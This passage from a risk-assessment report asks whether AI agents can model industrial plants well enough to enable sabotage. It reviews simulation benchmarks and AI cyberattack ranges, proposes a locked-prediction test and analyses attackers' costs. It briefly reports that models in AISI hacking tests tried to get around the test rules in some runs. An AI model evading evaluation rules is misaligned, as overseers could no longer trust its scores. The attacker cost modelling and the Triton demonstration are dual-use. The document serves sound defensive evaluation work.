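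This is encouraging, but the list was lenient, because five of the seven models that the builder rated "not good" overall also passed. The agents had seen the measurements beforehand, so the test showed that they could build a model that reproduced known behaviour, but not whether they could predict anything new. The test also used a magnet that fits on a desk, which lacks an industrial plant's staff, separate protection system and decades of repairs.

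Schweidtmann's ammonia plant has not been built, so Schweidtmann compared the simulation with published industry figures instead of measurements. The simulated pressure in the main reaction loop was 154 bar, within the published range of 100 to 250 bar, and 25.5 percent of the gas reacted on each pass, within the range of 20 to 30 percent. Two real plants could both fall within these ranges and still behave quite differently in an emergency. One of the agents had also opened the document containing some of the reference figures during the design work, although Schweidtmann found no sign that this affected the design.

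Two tests of AI agents drew on industrial work, but neither compared the results with a real plant. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) describes a structural analysis case taken from a real building project, but the researchers supplied the reference results. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) used a company's existing simulation of a crystallisation process, with parameters fitted to make it realistic, and the agents ran experiments on it rather than writing it.

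| Study | Does it run? | Is the physics consistent? | Does it match a reference or specification? | Does it match measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CRAFTS | 75 of 82 flowsheets | Included in the checks | Connections score 0.78 out of 1 | Not tested |
| Schweidtmann | Yes, one ammonia plant | Mass balances close | Mostly within or near industry ranges | No such plant exists |
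| Zhang and colleagues, SimuVerity | 86.5% of attempts | Part of the score | 42.9 out of 100 | Not tested |
| Wang, Claude Sonnet 5 | 125 to 131 of 132 repaired models | Not reported separately | 26 to 32 of 50 new models | Not tested |
| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira | Required | Does not apply | 93 of 108 attempts | Not tested |
| Frochte and Schmidt | Required | 67 of 68 motors | 80 of 138 attempts on simulated devices | 14 of 35 attempts on a laboratory magnet |

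The last row combines 138 attempts by the nine AI models that produced at least one accurate fit. Results varied widely among these models, and Claude Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol solved all four simulated devices every time.

### Running, correcting and checking

Agents, like people, rarely write a correct simulation on the first attempt. An agent writes a draft and runs it. If the software stops because a value is missing, the agent adds the value and tries again. Once the simulation runs, the agent can check the results and correct anything implausible, such as a tank that fills while its inlet is closed. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes agents that develop chemical flowsheets this way.

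This loop accounts for much of the agents' success. Zhang and colleagues chose ten SimuVerity tasks that Opus 4.8 had done well and repeated them without letting it run simulations, though it could still build and compile its models. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9. Tasks chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower when repeated, but not 90 percent lower. In CRAFTS, switching off the repair stage cut the share of successful flowsheets from 91.5 to 18.3 percent.

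An agent can't discover a wrong assumption by running a simulation that contains it. Suppose it assumes that a tank's drain is clean. The simulated water settles at 4 m, which looks reasonable, and repeating the run gives the same result. A single reading of 4.94 m from the real tank shows that something is wrong. The agent may still have to find out whether the cause is the drain, the inflow or the level sensor, but without the reading it has no reason to look.

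Schweidtmann tested how many errors automatic checks could find without any outside measurement. The software behind the ammonia project has 466 rules. Some check that files agree, for instance that a pipe has the same diameter in a list and on a drawing. Others check the format of the files, whether mass balances close, or whether the design meets certain safety requirements. The checks caught all 19 errors that Schweidtmann had written with the rules in mind. A separate agent then planted 12 errors without seeing the rules, and the checks caught only four. They missed, among others, a relief valve set above the design pressure of its vessel and a valve that would open instead of closing when it failed. They also missed all four further values that were implausible but did not contradict anything else, such as a pressure wrong by a factor of ten.

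In another trial, an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20 percent. All the error checks passed, although the pipes and equipment kept their old sizes and the gas or liquid in 36 pipes would have moved faster than the design allowed. Schweidtmann sums up the difficulty as "Consistent is not correct." The agent itself noticed and reported the unchanged sizes and excessive speeds.

Agents don't always act on the measurements they have. Of the 58 failed attempts on Frochte and Schmidt's simulated devices, 39 produced models that did not fit the data the agent had used to build them. The agents knew the noise level and had calculated their own errors, so dividing those errors by the noise level would have shown that the fit was poor. In 23 of the 39 cases, the agent's report mentioned a remaining error or a limitation of the model.

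Many of these failures had the same cause. The recordings gave the force on a device at regular intervals, but the real force had switched on abruptly. The agents joined the recorded points with straight lines, which turned each sudden step into a ramp and delayed it slightly. They compensated for the delay by choosing a wrong mass, about 1 percent too low in one task and about 2.5 percent off in another. Several AI models from different companies arrived at almost the same wrong values, so comparing their answers would have increased confidence in a mistake.

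Frochte and Schmidt repeated three of the worst-performing combinations of AI model and task, this time telling the agents how small the error had to be. Thirteen of 24 attempts succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. The agents that succeeded had found a better way to reconstruct the force. A clear target makes agents examine the evidence more closely, so it helps only when they have evidence to examine.

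Measurements also test a model only under the conditions they cover. In one task, 19 models closely reproduced recordings of a sled on a spring, sliding with friction. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the force, the best stayed accurate, but the worst had an error more than 1,000 times the noise, a difference the original comparison had not revealed.

AI agents can also write tests for simulations, but those tests can be wrong too. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) checks each AI-written test by running it on one program known to be correct and others known to be faulty. A good test has to accept the correct program and reject the rest. This method works for textbook calculations because an expert can supply the correct program, but nobody has a correct program for a particular refinery.

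### Cheaper labour and new information

AI clearly reduces the work of writing a simulation. Although Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had designed the software, they took 12 to 14.5 minutes to build each of two factory models by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 typically took about a minute and a half. AI model charges were about $30 for the ammonia plant simulation and about $224 for the complete design package. These figures exclude the session that coordinated the agents, the human expertise behind the tools and any independent review. Schweidtmann does not claim that the agents were more productive than a team of engineers.

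Agents can also run the experiments that follow, as they did with the crystallisation model. The trial and error that occupied Krotofil's team on the simulated vinyl acetate plant should now be much faster.

None of this adds information about a particular plant. Training gives an AI model a great deal of general information about plants, and the model can write the tank equation in seconds. But it needs a document or a measurement to establish that this tank's drain has narrowed by a tenth or that somebody has fitted a float switch at 4.5 m.

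Agents are good at extracting such details from documents they are given. The builder of the switching magnet gave some agents a scaled drawing with only one length marked. Four of five simulation models that Claude Opus 5 then wrote had the radius of the magnet's pole correct to within 1 percent, although that dimension appeared nowhere in the text. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) uses AI to convert old piping and instrumentation drawings into a machine-readable map of how a plant's equipment connects. In CRAFTS, removing the process diagrams reduced the success rate from 91.5 to 25.6 percent.

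A drawing shows the intended layout, though, and the plant may have changed since. Documents can disagree even in a new project whose files are linked by software. Within days of the start of the ammonia design, the datasheet for its main furnace gave a heat output of 68,616 kW and the flowsheet gave 69,829 kW, because an agent had updated one and not the other. The difference was less than 2 percent, and no check reported it. In a refinery that contractors have rebuilt for 40 years, there has been much more time for differences between the plant and its documents to build up.

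## How to test whether an AI model can build a process model that matters

Companies and government institutes already test how well AI models attack industrial systems, and the scores have risen quickly. But in the published tests, someone else has already built the plant, so an AI model can score very well without being able to predict how an unfamiliar plant would behave.

### Attacks on ready-made plants

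Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, helps run test platforms for CISA, including one that imitates a water treatment plant. Its researchers used Claude to build ALOHA, an agent that recreates known attacks. A defender describes an attack in text, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out on the isolated platform. The defender can then see whether new protection stops the attack. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that recreating an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours, when such work typically takes weeks.

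The comparison with weeks is PNNL's own estimate, and nobody seems to have timed a human team on the same task. The researchers also gave Claude ready-made tools. When one failed, Claude found another way to reach the same goal, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

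In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, one of the developers says that a person needed 20 to 30 days to recreate the methods in a criminal group's leaked manual, while ALOHA needs about an hour. In this example and the previous one, the agent started from a written account of what others had already done. If the original attackers had needed to understand a plant, they had already done that work.

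The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can plan and complete an attack on a simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In results published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that its simulated networks were small and undefended, and that the model started with access to them.

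Later models have done better, at least on networks and devices. Jones (2026) describes tests in which Claude helped attack controllers that water utilities use, in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. In October, the consulting company Booz Allen published results from an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes.

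AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, with no plant attached. Both models solved it in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI observed that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools. The result is mildly relevant because someone modelling a plant needs to work in much the same way. But experiments on a test network give results almost at once, and the models could keep experimenting on the target itself.

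Dragos' *AI in the Breach* also provides evidence from the real intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, drawing on more than 350 files from the attack. The intruder had not previously planned to target industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it, but Claude recognised the gateway to the control systems within hours of the intruder entering the office network. Dragos concluded that the AI models had saved the intruder time without adding any new industrial capability. Since nobody reached the plant, the case can't show whether Claude could have predicted how the pumps would respond.

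The tests have the same limitation for a different reason. A range already contains the physics it needs, just as a template in Expedition Cloud would already contain a copy of a network. On a range, an AI model can send a command, read the response and adjust, whereas someone rehearsing away from the target has to predict the response beforehand. The crystallisation agents in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* likewise had a ready-made model. Civilian benchmarks do require agents to build simulations, but they rarely include a check against real equipment.

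*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing evaluations as ad hoc and proposes examining the whole chain of an attack to find what they miss. For attacks meant to damage equipment, process modelling is one of the things they miss.

### Predictions for an unfamiliar plant

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI model predicts the behaviour of an unfamiliar industrial plant before anyone runs the plant to find out. A safe version could use a small laboratory plant or a fictional one that the organisers simulate in detail.

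A fictional plant is cheap to run many times, and its builders can include old equipment and unusual controls without endangering anyone. But its "real" behaviour also comes from equations, so an AI model might choose the same textbook equations as the organisers and score better than it would on real equipment. A laboratory plant avoids this problem, but it is smaller and simpler than an industrial one. It would probably be best to run most trials on fictional plants and then check the main result on a laboratory plant.

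Every participant would get the same packet of drawings, equipment data, control descriptions and recorded readings. The packet should have gaps and contradictions, as a real plant's files do. Participants would build a model and use it to answer ordinary engineering questions, such as what happens if the feed falls by a tenth or a pump stops. The organisers would choose the questions, so nobody would have to design an attack.

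Participants would hand their predictions to an outside body, which would lock them before the organisers ran any trials and revealed the measurements. This order matters because it is easy to improve a model once the answer is known, as it was for the reconstruction of the Iberian blackout and for Frochte and Schmidt's magnet.

The open water tank shows what such a test could reveal. Suppose the hidden tank has scale in its drain and a float switch that shuts off the inflow when the level reaches 4.5 m and keeps it off until somebody resets it. The drain constant on the drawing is 0.01, the value for a clean tank. The records show a steady level of 4 m at an inflow of 18 litres a second, which points to a constant of 0.009. The switch appears in one line of the maintenance log. The organisers ask what will happen if the inflow rises to 22.5 litres a second.

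| | Level after 4 minutes | Switch acts after | Level after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tank | 4.47 m | 4 min 15 s | 1.81 m |
| Model based on the drawing | 4.26 m | Never | 4.53 m |
| Model based on the drawing and records | 4.47 m | Never | 4.99 m |
| Model based on the drawing, records and log | 4.47 m | 4 min 15 s | 1.81 m |

Adding the records makes the model exact for the first four minutes, but at ten minutes it is less accurate than the cruder model, because both leave out the switch and the one with the correct drain predicts a faster rise. A single score for the whole ten minutes could therefore rank the worse model of the tank higher, which is a good reason to score the process and its protection separately.

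### Scoring the predictions

For the process, a simple score compares a model's errors with those of a prediction that nothing will change:

E = √[Σ(yₖ − ŷₖ)² / Σ(yₖ − y₀)²]

Here yₖ is a measured value, ŷₖ is the prediction for the same moment, and y₀ is the value at the start of the trial. A perfect prediction scores 0. A score of 1 means the model did no better than predicting no change. Over the first four minutes, the model based on the drawing alone scores about 0.45, and the other two score 0.

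The model would have to predict the whole trial without receiving new readings. Otherwise it could score well by predicting one second at a time, as the learned models of the SWaT plant mostly did. In trials where the process hardly changes, the errors need to be compared with something else, such as sensor noise, because dividing them by a near-zero change makes even tiny errors look large.

The organisers should calculate this score separately for normal and unfamiliar operation. They can create unfamiliar conditions safely by leaving part of a plant's permitted range out of the packet. For instance, if the records cover levels from 3.5 to 4.2 m, a trial might go up to 4.4 m. A large gap between the two scores would mean the model reproduces the recordings but has captured little of the process behind them.

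Predictions about protection need a different score, because protection either acts or doesn't. Suppose it acts in 15 of 20 trials. A participant who always predicts that it will act is right 75 percent of the time without having learned anything about the plant. A fairer score averages the success rate in trials where protection acted and the success rate in trials where it didn't. That participant would get 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second, for an average of 50 percent. The organisers should also record whether the participant named the right device and how far off the predicted time was.

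Participants would also state how sure they are, for example by giving a range for each trial that they expect to contain the measured value with 90 percent probability. Interval coverage is the share of trials in which the measured value falls within the range. If the ranges contain only 60 percent of the measured values, the participant is overconfident, and someone who relied on the model would be taking more risk than they realised.

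Coverage alone would reward very wide ranges, since "between 0 and 5 m" is always right for a tank with a rim at 5 m. A standard remedy is the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the measurement falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For 90 percent ranges, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the measurement and the nearest end of the range. If the true level is 4.47 m, a range of 2 to 5 m scores 3.0, a range of 4.2 to 4.3 m scores slightly worse at 0.1 + 20 × 0.17 = 3.5, and a range of 4.4 to 4.6 m scores 0.2.

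Measuring coverage takes many trials. With ten trials, a participant whose ranges are exactly right would still miss three or more about 7 percent of the time. With 50 independent trials, the standard error is about four percentage points. A thousand readings from one trial don't count as a thousand trials, because a model that is wrong at one moment will usually be wrong at the next.

The study of crystallisation agents measured uncertainty differently, partly by counting features of the agents' language and calculating "fuzziness scores". Such measures can show whether an agent sounds unsure. To check whether it is unsure about the right things, testers can compare the ranges it gives with measurements.

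### AI, engineers and a ready-made model

A score of 0.3 in unfamiliar operation means little without knowing what others would have achieved with the same packet. The test needs four groups:

- AI agents working alone
- engineers without AI
- engineers with AI
- an off-the-shelf generic model with only the plant's size and basic settings filled in

The generic model is the easiest comparison to run and perhaps the most revealing. If an AI agent's model doesn't outperform it, the agent has learned nothing useful from the packet, even if its code looks impressive. The difference between the two groups of engineers shows how much AI helps people, which the AISI test of Zero Energy did not measure.

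Testing an AI model alone may give a poor idea of what a person could do with it. Liang and Groll (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected an AI agent to a commercial simulator so that users could run it in plain English. They found that oversimplification and calculation errors still made expert oversight necessary. An engineer might catch such errors in minutes, but might also trust a confidently stated mistake or spend an afternoon correcting something that was right, so an engineer using AI won't necessarily do better than either one alone.

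All the groups should have the same simulation software and the same deadline. The engineers should be assigned to groups at random, because the keenest users of AI might also be the best modellers. Another group of people who know computer security but not process engineering would be useful, since the intruder in Mexico seems to have been such a person.

The human groups will account for most of the cost. If error scores typically vary by 0.2 between teams working under the same conditions, the organisers would need about 16 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2. They would need fewer if each team modelled two plants, one with AI and one without, in random order. The AI agents can repeat the task many times for comparatively little money, but the organisers would learn little about other plants from repeated runs of one model on one plant, so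 they should vary the plants too.

### Public plants and leaked answers

The Tennessee Eastman process is a poor choice for this test because its equations, code and typical results are public, and an AI model has probably seen them in training. The model might reproduce the plant from memory and appear to have worked it out from the packet. Piga and Forgione raised the same concern about their two tanks.

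A model can score much lower on new hacking tasks than on old ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, and the new ones may be harder, but the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

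Organisers can use a fictional plant to tell fairly well whether an AI model is working from memory or from the packet it was given. They can take a public plant and make a second version with different pipes, constants and control settings but about the same difficulty. If the model does much better on the original, it is probably relying on memory. Its mistakes may also show this, for example if it uses a constant from the published plant that isn't in the new packet. Organisers can also ask for predictions without providing the packet. Good answers about the plant's quirks would then be suspicious.

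The main test should use a new plant, and the organisers should stop using that plant once its details are widely known. They could still publish the details of an older plant so that others can practise and criticise the method.

An AI agent could also find the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that in AISI's hacking tests, all five models examined tried to get around the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. An agent that found the code of the fictional plant could copy it and get a perfect score. The hidden simulation therefore has to run on a system that the agent can't reach. A laboratory plant carries less of this risk if the organisers run the trials after the deadline, because until then there are no measurements to find.

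### Harmless stand-ins for damage

An attacker who wants to destroy equipment needs to know when it will break. Participants in a test can't burst a vessel, but they can predict whether and when a harmless event will happen. In a laboratory, a lamp might light when the water level passes a mark, or a cheap pin might snap when the load on a shaft reaches a modest limit.

The contents of the packet determine what such a stand-in tests. If the packet gives the strength of the pin, participants only have to predict the load, which depends on how the process responds. If they have to estimate the strength from a material specification and a record of past use, the test comes closer to predicting damage. Even then, a new pin made for the test is much simpler than a bearing that has run for 20 years. A good result would therefore be stronger evidence that participants can predict the load on a machine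 than that they can predict whether the machine would survive it.

The organisers should set the limit in the locked test plan before anyone submits a prediction. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, set it where most of the models do well.

The organisers supply the questions in this test, so it doesn't measure whether an AI model could search for a harmful change by itself. This omission matters because a participant with an accurate process model could run such a search, as Krotofil and colleagues did by hand on their simulated plant. The test measures predictive accuracy instead because nobody has measured it, and because asking for the most harmful change would produce a result that is risky to publish.

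### Running the test and releasing the results

Few organisations have everything the test requires. Anthropic says that it supplied the AI model for the water plant study, that PNNL supplied the expertise and equipment, and that neither could have done the work alone. A test of process modelling would need a similar partnership, with an outside group to hold the locked predictions.

The organisers can publish the results that matter for public debate, which are the scores, the number of trials, the types of plant and the general reasons for failure. They should restrict access to the full packets, the submitted models and the agents' working notes, partly to keep them out of training data and partly because a successful method for reconstructing a plant from its files could help an attacker. Outsiders then can't check the work themselves, but a second team with access to the material could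 repeat a sample of the trials and publish its own conclusions.

AISI tested the GPT-6 models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, to measure what they could do. OpenAI has made those safeguards stricter. It reports that in its own test, which tries to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The process modelling test is worth running both with and without safeguards. The safeguards will probably make little difference, because modelling a water tank or a distillation column is ordinary engineering work that a model has no reason to refuse. If so, refusals would be a weak defence against this use of AI, and a developer could not count on them in its risk assessment.

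### Results that should change a risk assessment

Existing thresholds don't directly cover the ability to build a process model. OpenAI's safety framework rates an AI model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. An attack that damages a plant might require a process model, but the definition doesn't mention one. An AI model could therefore reach the threshold through network attacks alone, while one that is excellent at predicting how plants behave could stay well below it.

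Good scores in normal operation should change the risk estimate little, since a simple linear model can do well there. The estimate should rise if the AI-built model clearly beats the generic model on several new plants, both in unfamiliar operation and in predicting how protection systems behave, and if its ranges contain the true values about as often as claimed. The lead should also hold on a laboratory plant. If it disappears there, the AI model may only have been good at guessing how other people write simulations.

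The test should also measure how often a model gets everything right in the same trial. If it predicts the process, the protection and the timing correctly in 80 percent of trials each, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in only 51 percent of trials. That would be too unreliable for an attacker who has one chance at a particular plant and wants the damage to look like wear. It could be enough for someone who attacks many similar sites and accepts that about half the attempts will fail.

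Strong results from engineers using AI would also be a reason for concern, even if AI alone did badly. It would be most worrying if AI brought people without process training close to the level of experienced engineers, because far more hackers lack that training than have it. If AI only helps people who could already do the work, it mainly saves them time.

The organisers should also vary what the packet contains. Some participants might get only drawings, others drawings with records of normal operation, and others records that include start-ups and faults. If one kind of record sharply improves predictions, plant owners would have a specific reason to guard it better. If an AI model did nearly as well with only the drawings, guarding records would help less, and there would be a stronger case for protection that works regardless of what an attacker knows, such as a mechanical relief valve.

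The organisers and the people responsible for the risk assessment should agree on the thresholds before seeing any results. For example, they might require an error score below 0.2 in unfamiliar operation and a protection score of at least 90 percent. The numbers will be partly arbitrary, but choosing them afterwards would make it too easy to explain away an unwelcome result.

A poor result is reassuring only for the AI model and software tested, and only for a short time. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but a newer version did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the next models solved it every time. The organisers would therefore have to repeat the test for each major model, and sometimes for new versions of an old one, using plants that none of the models had seen.

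## What replicas and simulations cost an attacker

An attacker might settle for a less accurate model if it cost far less than a replica. Attackers don't publish their budgets, so most of the evidence is outsiders' estimates. Estimates for Stuxnet differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### Estimates for Stuxnet

The most thorough estimate is by Rebecca Slayton, a security scholar at Cornell University. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), a reply to a critic, she puts the attackers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's spending on defence at tens of millions. She describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates and says she made them largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, cites her work for a figure that sounds more precise than her own summary, $300 million for six years of research, development and implementation.

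The highest figure, $1 billion to $2 billion to develop Stuxnet, is third-hand. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump*, Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, reportedly gave it to someone who then told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Two well-known malware specialists, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the amount. One of the lower figures, $20 million to create the malware, is no better supported. A reader's comment on Cluley's blog post *Stuxnet* attributes it to Raiu. The two figures may not conflict, since the lower one could cover only the code and the higher one years of spying as well.

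Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, but the total is unknown. Half of $20 million is $10 million, and half of $300 million is $150 million, though the second total includes more than development. In a passage quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), Langner adds that most of the money for concealment went into the pressure attack. This fits his finding that the pressure routine was about ten times as complex as the one that changed the rotors' speed. It is still one engineer's judgement, but it suggests that someone who copied only the speed attack would have avoided most of the cost of concealment.

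Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replies that an influential case can be worth studying even if it isn't typical. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but not to use its cost to estimate the cost of attacking a food plant. Slayton also thinks there is little basis for generalising about such costs.

### A safety controller for under $10,000

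The best price estimate for the equipment comes from Di Pinto, Dragoni and Carcano (2018), who reconstructed Triton, the malware that entered a plant's safety system in 2017. In *TRITON*, they describe assembling a working Triconex controller, studying how it communicates and using the malware's capabilities on it. They give a budget of $5,000 to $10,000 for the controller, but it isn't clear whether this includes the extra ones they considered buying to take apart or keep as a spare.

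For a demonstration, they had the controller supervise a compressor that inflated and deflated a balloon. They then used the malware to change the controller's behaviour, and the balloon burst. This showed that code could run on the controller and have a physical effect. The demonstration didn't require a process model, because overfilling a balloon is known to burst it. The budget didn't cover anything that resembled a petrochemical plant.

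The researchers concluded that creating the malware did not require a state's resources. Their employer, Nozomi Networks (2018), told the press that the work had probably taken less effort, skill and money than people originally thought. Nozomi sells security products for industrial plants, so it benefits if such attacks look easy, but the price of the hardware is still believable.

The claim about effort is weaker. Di Pinto and colleagues don't report how many hours they worked, and they started with the malware, which already contained a working version of the controller's undocumented communication protocol. The malware's developers had to work out that protocol first.

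The team also wrote a program that imitates the controller, partly as a decoy to help defenders catch intruders. It runs on an inexpensive computer, and the manufacturer's diagnostic software identified it as a real controller. The researchers think someone could develop it until nobody could tell it from a real one. But they were able to write it because they had studied the real system, so in this case the cheap simulation depended on having a replica first.

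### Equipment, labour, information and failures

Equipment prices vary widely. A controller costs thousands of dollars, while uranium centrifuges aren't for sale on any ordinary market. The United States already had Libya's old centrifuges but still had to house and run them. Laboratory plants such as SWaT, the small water treatment works, fall between controllers and centrifuges. Their purchase price doesn't include the specialised staff, permits and repairs that Krotofil and colleagues warn about.

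Some simulation software, such as OpenFOAM, is free, and the code for the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant is public. Commercial simulators require a licence, and the fee doesn't cover hiring an engineer to find the right input values.

Labour probably costs more than equipment in most projects. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) argues that skilled labour, rather than technology, accounted for most of what Stuxnet cost both sides. In a smaller project, three specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $900,000 over a year and a half, which is about as long as Krotofil's team spent on the simulated vinyl acetate plant. The $900,000 is 90 times the upper end of the budget for the Triconex controller. The $200,000 figure is an assumption and may be too high, since Langner notes that control engineers are comparatively poorly paid.

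Simulating Schweidtmann's ammonia plant cost roughly $30 in model charges, which suggests that AI can reduce labour costs more than any other cost. If AI cut the three specialists' project from 18 months to two, labour would cost $100,000 instead of $900,000. Labour would still be the largest expense if the only equipment were one controller.

The cost of information about the target is harder to reduce. Slayton calls intelligence the great expense of Stuxnet. Much of what engineers know about running a plant is never written down, so an attacker may need human spies, who are expensive and take risks. SecurityWeek reports that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer in 2005 to get into Natanz, a couple of years before Stuxnet was triggered. An AI model that writes excellent simulations doesn't shorten this kind of intelligence work.

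Langner considers this obstacle less serious, at least at ordinary plants with standard control systems. Even at Natanz, Langner expected the design to be top secret but found a good deal of it in footage from Iranian television. Both views can be right, because knowledge of a product is more widely shared than knowledge of a particular plant. AI can help an outsider learn about a type of pump, but perhaps only someone at the plant knows that one of its pumps has been running badly.

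The cost of failed attempts is the hardest to estimate, because hardly anyone records them. Slayton points out that false starts are part of the cost of an intrusion, but successful intruders rarely reveal them. She asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts it took to break into a system. The organisers hadn't collected the data, because recording every attempt would have distracted the participants. Sanger's sources mention several false starts in the centrifuge tests but don't say what they cost.

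Simulation lets an attacker test some failures at almost no cost. A simulated compressor can fail a thousand times overnight without needing to be replaced. But if the model doesn't match the plant, the attacker discovers the error at the target, where a mistake can expose the operation, as it did for Triton's developers.

### When a simulation is worth more than a replica

An attacker can weigh these costs against the chance of success. Let R be the cost of preparing with a replica and S the cost of preparing with a simulation. The chances of success are p_R and p_S. Success brings a gain V, and failure brings a loss L, such as exposure or wasted access. The expected results are:

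Replica: p_R·V − (1 − p_R)·L − R

Simulation: p_S·V − (1 − p_S)·L − S

The simulation is the better choice if its expected result is higher. Rearranging gives:

R − S > (p_R − p_S)(V + L)

The left side is the money saved by not building a replica, and the right side is the expected loss from a lower chance of success.

In a hypothetical case, a replica costs R = 10 and a simulation costs S = 1, in units that could be millions of dollars. The chance of success is p_R = 0.8 with the replica and p_S = 0.5 with the simulation. The simulation saves 9 but lowers the chance of success by 0.3, so the better choice switches at V + L = 9/0.3 = 30.

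| Gain V | Loss L | Result with replica | Result with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −7 | −1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 29 |

In the first row, the simulation is better than the replica, but an attacker who cared about the expected result would use neither. The comparison leaves out the chance that somebody notices the preparation. It also covers only attackers who choose one method, but an attacker could use a simulation to discard bad ideas and then test the best one on a replica.

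Information that both methods require adds the same amount to R and S, so it affects whether the attack is worthwhile but not which method is the better choice. If spying on the target costs another 20, all the results in the table fall by 20, and only the attacker in the last row still gains. A simulation may need information that a replica doesn't, such as the load at which a machine breaks.

### Precise sabotage and unreliable disruption

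A state that wants to destroy particular machines without being noticed has a high V + L. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at roughly $10 billion a year, and concludes that neither was likely to be fixated on costs. She thinks Stuxnet delayed the programme by less than three months, which would have been worth at most $2.5 billion. If the attackers had expected that gain, each extra percentage point in the chance of success would have been worth up to $25 million to them. If they had expected the delay of 18 months to two years given in internal US estimates, each point would have been worth $150 million to $200 million. Trials on machines the government already owned were therefore easy to justify.

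Such a state also defines success narrowly. A simulation might be good enough to predict that a rotor will break, but not that it will break after three months in a way that looks like poor workmanship. A stricter definition is likely to widen the gap between p_R and p_S.

A group that wants publicity may lose little from failure and may not care which plant it damages. Suppose it attacks ten plants and would be satisfied with damaging three. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the group reaches its goal 94.5 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent per plant would increase this to 99.99 percent. With the same preparation costs as before, the replica would be worth buying only if V + L for the whole campaign exceeded about 165, instead of 30.

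The attempts may well not be independent. If all ten plants use the same equipment and the model is wrong about it, all ten attacks could fail together. In the extreme case, the whole campaign again has a 50 percent chance of success, and the switch returns to 30.

A group that wants to damage as many of the ten plants as possible pays for the replica once and improves its chances at all of them, so the replica becomes worthwhile when V + L exceeds only 3 per plant. Unreliable disruption therefore favours simulation mainly when the attacker needs only a few successes. Langner expects attackers to spread their costs similarly with software, since experts could package their methods in tools for less skilled people to use at many sites.

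### Cheaper models and the chance of success

If AI reduced the cost of a simulation by 90 percent, from 1 to 0.1, without improving its accuracy, the point above which an attacker prefers the replica would rise only from V + L = 30 to 33, because the simulation was already cheap compared with the replica. An attacker with V + L = 32 would now be sensible to give up the replica, even though the chance of success would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

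If AI instead raised the simulation's chance of success to 70 percent without changing its price, the switching point would move from 30 to 90. In this example, accuracy matters far more than price. Cheap labour could add some accuracy by letting an attacker run more experiments and compare several models, but it can't reveal an undocumented float switch or the wear on a bearing.

Lower prices could still lead to more damage by attracting new attackers. With V = 5 and L = 4, an attack prepared by simulation has an expected result of −0.5 at the old price and +0.4 at the new one, so it becomes worth trying. For example, eight out of ten attackers with replicas might succeed. If 20 newcomers with simulations join them and ten of the newcomers succeed, successful attacks rise from eight to 18, though the success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent.

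Defenders can use cheaper modelling too. Scholars disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open which side AI will favour. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, expects the net advantage to vary from tool to tool. Plant owners start with an advantage in process modelling because they already have the drawings, the recorded data and a plant to check the predictions against. They still have to do the checking, which power companies neglected before the 1996 blackout.

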